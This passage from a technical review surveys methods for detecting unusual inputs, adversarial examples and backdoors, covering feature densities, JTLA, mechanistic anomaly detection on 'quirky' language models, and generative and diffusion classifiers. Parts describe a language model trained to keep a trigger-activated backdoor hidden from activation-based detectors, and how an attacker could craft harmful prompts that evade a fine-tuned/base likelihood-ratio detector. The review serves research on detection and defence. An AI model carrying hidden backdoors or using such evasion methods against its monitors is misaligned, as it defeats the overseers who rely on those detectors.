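| DenseNet | Feature density | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.932 |
| DenseNet | Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| DenseNet | Calibrated confidence | 0.806 | 0.740 | 0.859 |
| Wide ResNet | Feature density | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| Wide ResNet | Mahalanobis distance | 0.759 | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| Wide ResNet | Calibrated confidence | 0.786 | 0.826 | 0.860 |
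| None | PixelCNN likelihood | 0.202 | 0.821 | 0.007 |

The feature density avoids the reversal that the pixel likelihood shows on house numbers and clothing. Its detection performance also depends heavily on the classifier. The Wide ResNet labelled 80 percent of test images correctly and the DenseNet only 73 percent, yet the DenseNet's features were much better for detection. This may be because Shao and colleagues changed the DenseNet's last layer to limit the range of its features.

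They also tested whether each density could find the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images. The PixelCNN gave correctly and incorrectly labelled images almost the same likelihoods, although a statistical test detected a small difference. This is direct evidence that a data-only density catches few errors on unaltered images. The feature density separated the two groups more clearly. It found the Wide ResNet's mistakes about as well as calibrated confidence did, but was worse at finding the DenseNet's.

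The results differed on adversarial examples. Feature density detected them with an AUROC between 0.76 and 1, depending on the attack and the classifier, while confidence was unreliable.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether moving unusual features to a denser region before classification would correct mistakes. The DenseNet's accuracy rose only from 72.7 to 73.4 percent, because the procedure corrected some mistakes but caused others. Low feature density is a sign of an error, but raising the density usually does not fix it.

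### Comparing every layer with the predicted label

A density over features need not depend on which label the classifier chose. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) presents JTLA, which checks whether each layer's activations fit the predicted label.

At each layer, JTLA finds the k labelled examples with the most similar activations and counts how many belong to each class. It compares these counts with what is usual for inputs that get the same predicted label. If kᵢ neighbours belong to class i and the usual share is πᵢ, the score for the layer is

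T = Σ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)).

This is also a likelihood ratio, but it is based on the classes of the neighbours rather than the density of the input. Suppose inputs labelled "dog" usually have 90 percent dogs and 5 percent cats among their neighbours. If an input's ten neighbours are nine dogs and one cat, T is 0.7, but if they are two dogs and eight cats, T is 19.2.

JTLA turns each layer's score into a p-value, the share of normal inputs with a score at least as high, and combines the p-values into one. To detect OOD inputs, it flags those with a low combined p-value for their predicted label. To detect adversarial examples, it also calculates how well the input fits every other class and uses

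log (highest p-value among the other classes / p-value for the predicted class).

If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that f labels it "dog", the photograph's activations in many layers may still be typical of a cat and unusual for a dog, which makes this ratio high.

Raghuram and colleagues report average precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, averaged over thresholds. The attacks in this table could not be tailored to the detector, and projected gradient descent could change each pixel value by at most 1 level.

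| Data | Attack | All layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Projected gradient descent | 0.738 | 0.635 |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 0.771 | 0.740 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.966 | 0.966 |

JTLA detected Carlini–Wagner attacks better than it detected projected gradient descent attacks, the reverse of the usual result for detectors that use only the image. This may be partly because the projected gradient descent attacks were allowed to change the image only very slightly. But the results show that an attack can be easy to detect from a classifier's activations even if it leaves few traces in the image.

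Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on CIFAR-10, with house numbers and new classes from CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and on digits, with letters as OOD data. JTLA did better than two other methods that learned only from normal data, but worse than a version of the Mahalanobis detector that also trained on outliers.

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) uses a simpler method that checks each neuron separately. It records the range of activations that each neuron produces on normal data, leaving out the most extreme 1 or 0.1 percent at each end. An input's score is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their range. With 4,416 neurons and 1 percent left out at each end, a normal input has about 88 neurons out of range on average.

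Using an ImageNet classifier, RangeAD detected astronomical images with an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.963, depending on the settings. The best of three separate detectors reached 0.676. One of those detectors, an isolation forest, did slightly better than RangeAD on optical illusions involving animals. The comparison did not include deep likelihood ratios. Hinkamp and colleagues argue that a separate detector's definition of "normal" may not match the inputs that the classifier can handle. RangeAD is also very fast because it uses activations that the classifier already computes.

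### Unusual reasons for an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a network has produced for unusual reasons, whether or not the input is unusual. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem in 2022. Researchers usually study it with backdoors. For example, an attacker might add images with a small checkerboard pattern to the training data and label them all "airplane", so that the network learns to classify any image with the pattern as an airplane. If someone puts the pattern on a photograph of a real airplane, the network's output is correct, but it may be based on the pattern rather than the wings.

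The detector learns what is normal from a trusted set of inputs on which the network is known to work as intended. A drawing of a dog would count as normal if the network recognised it by the same features it uses for a photograph of a dog. A likelihood ratio cannot show whether the features were the same, because it is computed without information about how the network reached its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and then had to identify the Bob-like cases among harder questions. The test used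 different names from those the detectors had learned from, because a detector could otherwise succeed by recognising the names it knew. The new names made detection harder in most tasks.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tasks, averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
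| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The population task was also an unfair test of the detectors, because almost all the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the harder ones.

One detector was a likelihood ratio of two Gaussians, one fitted to activations on trusted questions and the other to activations on unlabelled test questions. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.828, hardly better than the 0.816 of the Mahalanobis distance, which did not use the test questions. Johnston and colleagues also tried a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance but dropped it because it did worse than the plain one.

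The Mahalanobis distance worked about equally well on Mistral whether the faulty rule gave the right answer (0.828) or a wrong one (0.790). A detector of unusual reasons should behave this way, but it means that many of its alarms are for correct answers. The detector may instead be responding to something the Bob-like names have in common, and not to the faulty rule itself.

### Changing the weights instead of reading the activations

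*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether the same weights matter for a new input as for trusted ones. The method makes many copies of the network with slightly different weights and records how each copy's loss changes. For a new input, the loss measures how far the copy's answer is from the original network's, so the method does not need the correct label. The score is the correlation, across the copies, between the losses for the new input and for the trusted inputs.

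For example, four copies might produce these losses:

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| New airplane | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Cat with the checkerboard pattern | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The network probably recognises both airplanes with the same weights, so changes to those weights that make one answer worse also make the other worse. The answer for the cat depends on weights that detect the pattern, and its losses change independently of the airplanes' losses.

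Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why a successful backdoor has to change the weights in ways that barely affect normal answers. If it relied on weights to which normal answers are sensitive, installing it would reduce accuracy and somebody would probably notice. They confirmed this in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, but not yet in large networks.

On image backdoors, they use the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

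DER = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2,

which counts a negative fall as zero. A defence with no effect scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100 to 10 percent and costs 4 percentage points of accuracy scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

The method's average rating over 25 combinations of attack and dataset was also 0.93 when 5 percent of the training images were poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. With only 0.1 percent poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The ratings are somewhat optimistic, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, and in practice nobody would know that threshold in advance.

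On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, a version of the method that compares all test inputs with each other also detected projected gradient descent attacks with an AUROC of 0.982 and attacks using the simpler fast gradient sign method with 0.880. This version needs the whole set of test inputs before it can judge any of them.

The version that judges inputs one at a time was slightly worse at detecting OOD data than the best existing scores. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.865 on similar datasets and 0.904 on less similar ones, while a score based on distance to the nearest training examples reached 0.906 and 0.930. An unfamiliar image does not necessarily make a classifier use unusual weights, so a method designed to find unusual reasons may not be the best way to find unfamiliar inputs.

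The method is also slow. On a language model with 2 billion weights, it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs it flags.

### Combining scores and retraining the classifier

Combining output scores and feature scores would help if they failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the highest class probability and the Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and adding them. The sum did better than either score on photographs of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on new classes similar to those in ImageNet. ViM, a more sophisticated combination, was no more consistent.

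One reason is that a network computes its class probabilities from the same last-layer features that the Mahalanobis distance uses. If dogs and cats have the same features, they also get the same class probabilities, so adding the scores cannot separate them. Johnston and colleagues similarly found that, in language models, simply combining activations with estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer did not improve detection, even though the two kinds of score were somewhat independent.

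Another option is to train the classifier to produce more useful scores. Outlier exposure trains it to spread its probability evenly over all classes on a chosen set of outlier images. Li and colleagues found that this improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. The training also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes with a changed appearance. The classifier had learned to be uncertain about images it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

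They also tried adding a "none of these" class. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers to represent that class. The classifier recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. The outliers play the same role as the proxy in a likelihood ratio, and choosing them presents the same difficulty.

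### Attackers who know the detector

Using the classifier does not by itself make a detector robust to an informed attacker. An attacker who can compute gradients through the classifier can usually do the same for a score s_f based on it, and can search for a change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), wrong label) + λ s_f(x + δ)

as small as possible. Here L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding detection.

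With output scores, the second term may not even be necessary, since a confident wrong answer already looks normal.

Raghuram and colleagues built an attack against methods that rely on neighbours, including their own, JTLA. The attacker knows the classifier completely and the detector partly, and changes the image until its neighbours in the classifier's layers belong to the wrong class. JTLA still did better than most other methods on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, the version of JTLA that the attack targeted became much less effective as the changes grew, while another version did better.

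An attacker who controls training can also hide a backdoor from detectors that use activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a language model to respond to a trigger while keeping its activations close to normal. The Mahalanobis distance detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.943 for an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. Their own influence-based score detected the hidden backdoor almost perfectly, but the training had penalised only what a Mahalanobis detector could detect. Training the model to evade the influence-based score would be a harder test.

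## Models that classify by their own likelihood

A generative classifier uses the same model to classify inputs and to detect unusual ones. The model learns p(x|y), the probability of an input within each class, and p(y), the frequency of each class. Their product is the joint probability p(x, y). The classifier picks the label with the largest p(x, y), and summing p(x, y) over all labels gives p(x). An attack that changes the label therefore has to change the likelihoods that the detector checks.

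Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, define three rules for rejecting an input x with predicted label F(x):

- the marginal rule rejects x if p(x) is low
- the logit rule rejects x if p(x, F(x)) is low compared with normal inputs of class F(x)
- the divergence rule rejects x if its class probabilities differ greatly from those that are usual for the label F(x).

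The first two rules are nearly the same when F is the generative classifier itself. The largest of K terms is at least 1/K of their sum, so

log p(x) − log K ≤ log p(x, F(x)) ≤ log p(x).

With ten classes, log p(x) and log p(x, F(x)) differ by at most 2.3 if F chooses the class y with the highest p(x, y). They can differ far more if F is a separate classifier, because p(x) may be high while p(x, F(x)) is low.

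### A two-class example

Suppose a single number describes each animal, cats follow N(0, 1), dogs follow N(10, 1), and the two are equally common. A generative classifier with these densities labels values below 5 "cat" and values above 5 "dog". An attacker who starts from a typical cat at 0 has to move it past 5 to change the label.

| Input | Label | log p(x\|label) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0 | cat | −0.9 |
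| The same cat, moved to 5.1 | dog | −12.9 |
| Dog at 10 | dog | −0.9 |

Fewer than one real dog in a million has a log-likelihood as low as −12.9, so the detector flags the altered cat. If the threshold flags 1 percent of dogs, the attacker has to move the cat to about 7.4 to avoid detection, where it resembles a dog.

The logit rule could also catch another classifier's mistake on an unaltered input. If that classifier labelled the cat at 0 a dog, p(x) would be typical, but log p(x|dog) would be −50.9.

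The protection depends on the densities being right. Suppose the model wrongly moves 1 percent of the dogs' probability into the narrow interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The dog density there becomes 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, while the cat density is only 0.24. The model now labels a cat at 1 as a dog, with a log-likelihood of −0.7, higher than the average for real dogs, and neither the marginal rule nor the logit rule flags it.

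This model would look excellent in ordinary tests. The average log-likelihood of dogs falls by only 0.01, and the model mislabels about 0.5 percent of cats. But an attacker who can change an input by up to 0.5 can move about 25 percent of cats into the interval.

### The argument for a shared model

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma object to detectors that use a separately trained generative model, such as the PixelCNN in PixelDefend. The generative model can learn very different features from the classifier, so an attack may exploit the classifier's features without affecting the generative model's likelihood. A generative classifier uses the same features for classification and detection, and it computes the likelihoods when it chooses a label.

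They tested this idea with variational autoencoders that take the label into account. These worked well on MNIST digits, but the two they tried on all ten CIFAR-10 classes labelled fewer than half of the images correctly. The main experiments on photographs therefore used only airplanes and frogs, which the generative classifiers told apart with more than 90 percent accuracy.

Four generative classifiers kept accuracies between 67 and 84 percent when projected gradient descent changed pixels by up to 5 percent of their range. The test used photographs that every model had labelled correctly before the attack. Changes of up to 10 percent were visible and usually fooled the classifier, and the marginal and logit rules failed to detect these attacks.

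Attacks made for one generative classifier worked fairly well on others, but attacks did not transfer well between generative and discriminative classifiers (those that learn p(y|x) directly). This suggests that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses. It does not show that a separate generative model misses attacks in practice, but Uesato and colleagues showed that it can, with an attack that evaded a separate PixelCNN.

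Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also designed an attack that targeted the classifier and detector together. It lowered the detection rate, but the classifier then labelled more of the attacked images correctly. They do not claim that generative classifiers resist every attack.

### Undetectable errors in a nearly perfect model

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can have undetectable adversarial examples. Their construction resembles the narrow interval in the example above, but in high dimensions the attack can work on almost half of all inputs.

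The first class lies almost entirely in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, with a small share λ₁ inside the ball. The second class lies mostly far away, with an even smaller share λ₂ inside the ball, so an input inside the ball almost certainly belongs to the first class. The model matches the second class's distribution exactly but spreads the first class evenly over the ball and the shell together.

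In 3,072 dimensions, with a shell of thickness 0.01, the ball contains only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the combined volume. When λ₁ = 10⁻³ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶, the model gives the ball far too little probability under the first class and confidently assigns inputs in the ball to the second. An attacker can move any input from the shell into the ball by changing it by at most 0.01, and this raises the input's likelihood by a factor of about 20 million. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on the first class is only 0.02 below a perfect model's.

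The proof shows that a good fit does not guarantee detection, but real images may not have this geometry. So Fetaya and colleagues also trained versions of Glow to classify images.

### How little the label contributes to the likelihood

Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to can improve its average log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3. The log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands, so learning the classes improves the ordinary training objective very little. Glow reached only 56.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification term to the objective raised accuracy to 83.2 percent but made the density estimate slightly worse.

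The same imbalance undermines the logit rule. A log-likelihood gap of about 14 is enough to make a ten-class model 99.999 percent sure of a label. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as 6, its value in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods normally vary by much more than this from image to image. When Fetaya and colleagues paired test images with the most likely wrong label, the likelihoods overlapped almost completely with those for the correct label. The gap of 50 in the cat example was easy to see only because each input was a single number.

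They then attacked the classifier and detector together. One attack started from a real image of the wrong class and moved it towards the image under attack, while keeping the wrong label and keeping its likelihood above the detector's threshold. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on no MNIST digit.

Fetaya and colleagues explained the difference by gradually mixing pairs of images from different classes. For CIFAR-10, the blends had slightly higher likelihoods on average than real photographs, and the detector accepted all of them, although its threshold rejected 21 percent of real test photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without crossing a region of low likelihood. Blends of MNIST digits usually fell below the threshold.

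To find the cause, they put CIFAR-10 photographs behind the digits. The classifier still recognised 98 percent of the digits, but blends again had high likelihoods. The problem was therefore the amount of detail unrelated to the label, not how hard the digits were to classify.

### Accuracy against density on ImageNet

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) trained normalizing flows on ImageNet with a setting β that controls how much the training emphasises correct labels over accurate densities. The detector flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. The last column gives the detector's average AUROC on images with fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog.

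| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no classification) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.679 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
| ∞ (labels only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 77.4 percent accuracy with about half the computation. The generative classifier nearly matched that accuracy only at settings where its out-of-distribution detection was close to chance or worse.

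Attacks still succeeded, but they needed changes roughly twice as large as those that fooled the ResNet. The detector caught some of them even when the attacker accounted for it. Mackowiak and colleagues also found that the generative classifiers labelled damaged images no better than the ResNet did, contrary to earlier claims about such models.

### Better densities without better robustness

A more powerful generative model can largely remove the trade-off between accuracy and density estimation. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a kind of diffusion model that computes likelihoods by solving a differential equation. It labelled 95.04 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.42 percent for a similar discriminative network. Its density estimate was also good, at 3.11 bits per dimension. Blends of two images had lower likelihoods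 than real images, as they should.

Yet projected gradient descent with changes of up to 8 levels made the model mislabel all 216 images tested. High likelihoods for blended images therefore cannot be the only reason that generative classifiers are vulnerable. The experiment measured only the labels, so it does not show whether a likelihood threshold would have rejected the attacked images.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that earlier successes may have been specific to MNIST, where the pixel distance between two images is a reasonable measure of how different they look, though it is a poor measure for photographs.

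### Diffusion classifiers from 2023 to 2026

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) obtained better results by estimating the likelihood from denoising errors. Its method adds noise to an image, has a diffusion model predict that noise once for each class, and picks the class with the smallest error. A second version alters the image's pixel values by up to 8 levels to raise p(x), without using a label, and then classifies the result.

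The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The spatial attack shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Changes of up to 8 levels | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 2.9% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' model | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
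| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 93.6% |
| Diffusion classifier after raising p(x) | 89.9% | 75.7% | 89.5% |

Raising p(x) helps here because it moves an attacked image back towards regions where the model's estimates are more reliable. The spatial attack had no effect on the plain diffusion classifier, possibly because the attack was poorly suited to it.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also show that an ideal diffusion model would resist all the attacks that make small pixel changes. However, their ideal model fits the test images as well as the training images, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle new images.

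An attack that tried to keep p(x) high was no more effective than the standard one. But exact gradients need so much memory that the most direct attack could only be run on a version with one step of raising p(x) instead of five, and that version's accuracy was 69.5 percent. Random noise can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test of diffusion defences in which accuracy under attack fell to 16.8 percent once the evaluators controlled the randomness. That paper mainly concerns models that clean an image for a separate classifier, and Chen, Dong and colleagues measured much less randomness in their own method.

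More recent work has found a clearer advantage for generative classifiers on non-adversarial changes to the data. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models on images and autoregressive models on text. If a discriminative classifier can get most labels right from a feature that merely correlates with them, such as the background behind a bird, training does little to make it learn anything else. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, including the bird, because it is trained to assign likelihoods to inputs.

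Li, Kumar and Pathak's classifiers did best on all five benchmarks. For the hardest group of bird photographs, accuracy was 79.4 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for ordinary training. On tissue images from a new hospital, it was 90.8 percent, compared with 78.3. On online comments, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 53.3 to 61.4 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6 to 79.8 percent. These benchmarks contain no attacks, and Li, Kumar and Pathak note that resistance to attacks has not carried over to natural changes in the data.

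Generative classifiers are also slow, because they need a likelihood for every class. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), which uses an autoregressive image model instead of a diffusion model, points out that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. Chen, Dong and colleagues avoided this by changing the last layer of their model to predict the noise for all classes at once.

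Adversarial training was still the standard defense against attacks in early 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on it. The paper uses diffusion models only during training, to supply extra images and features, so the finished classifier is no slower. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) instead trains small classifiers on the internal features of an existing diffusion model. These classifiers gain some robustness with little compute, but are less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

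### Ratios for dialogue systems

A voice assistant has to recognise requests that it cannot handle. Ren and colleagues had suggested that likelihood ratios might work better with class-conditional models, and Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, tried this on such requests. Their generative classifier predicts each word from the previous words and the label. The score is

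LLR(x) = log Σ p(x|y) p(y) − log p₀(x),

where the sum runs over all labels. The background model p₀ learns from sentences in which a random half of the words have been replaced.

They tested it on ROSTD, their own collection of about 4,600 out-of-domain requests. The writers of these requests had seen examples of what the assistant could do and deliberately asked for other things. The second dataset, SNIPS, has no out-of-domain requests, so they withheld some of its classes from training. The table gives the AUROC when replacement words are drawn in proportion to the square root of their frequency.

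| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.935 |
| Likelihood, no labels | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, no labels | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| Likelihood from the generative classifier | 0.974 | 0.852 |
| Ratio from the generative classifier | 0.982 | 0.942 |

Both the labels and the background model helped, but the background model's benefit depended on how the replacement words were drawn. On ROSTD, the other two ways of drawing them made the ratio without labels slightly worse than the plain likelihood. On SNIPS, the final advantage over the highest class probability was small compared with the variation between runs.

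This score depends on the classifier under study only if the assistant uses the generative classifier to interpret requests. If a separate network interprets them, the score is data-only again, even though the generative model learned from labels.

### Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model

Many language models come in two versions, a general base model and one fine-tuned on a particular kind of text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* uses the base model as the proxy:

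LLR(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x).

The paper inverts the ratio, so its high scores correspond to low LLRs. Fine-tuning the model on legal text should raise the probability of a legal document, while the probability of a recipe should rise less or fall. Anyone who has both models can compute the score without further training.

With Llama 2 models of 7 billion parameters, the ratio separated newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly, while the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008. The likelihood failed because the newsgroup posts are much longer, and each additional word lowers a text's probability. The ratio also reached 0.994 on ROSTD. On CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 known classes, it reached 0.917, compared with 0.982 for a method that uses the labels.

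The ratio did worse than the likelihood on some spam. With models fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, its AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the likelihood. Spammers often misspell words to evade filters. Both models assign misspelled words low probability, so much of the misspellings' effect cancels in the ratio. Fine-tuning the proxy on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to 1 (rounded), but that requires examples of the spam.

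Short questions were another difficulty, so the paper also scores the fine-tuned model's answers. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, gave an irrelevant calculation ending in "30". The table gives the AUROC for MetaMath and a model fine-tuned on legal text, with general questions from three datasets as the OOD data.

| Model | OOD questions | Question only | Answer only | Answer, given the question |
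|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| MetaMath | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Legal model | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Legal model | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Legal model | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Only the ratio for the answer alone was better than guessing in every row. The ratio for the answer given the question was best for MetaMath but mostly reversed for the legal model, so an engineer could not safely choose it without test data.

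### Attacks on the fine-tuned model

When the fine-tuned model is also the deployed one, this ratio has the advantage of depending on the model under study. Fine-tuning that model again changes p_fine-tuned and therefore the score of every input. The ratio loses this advantage if the company deploys a different model.

A score can depend on the model without detecting its errors. The question ratio measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of the question, not whether the answer is correct, so an ordinary mathematics problem that MetaMath gets wrong can have the same high LLR as one it gets right. Scoring the answer takes the model's output into account, but a wrong answer in the usual style can still look normal. If both models assign the same probability to a wrong digit in a calculation, that digit adds nothing to the LLR.

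The experiments cover unfamiliar subjects, new classes and spam, but not inputs designed to make the fine-tuned model fail. An attacker with access to both models could compute the ratio and search for a harmful prompt that works on the deployed model and has a high LLR, meaning that the deployed model assigns it a higher probability than the base model does. This may be harder than evading a separate detector, but the results on unfamiliar text do not show how much harder. The spam results suggest that unusual spelling might help the attacker.
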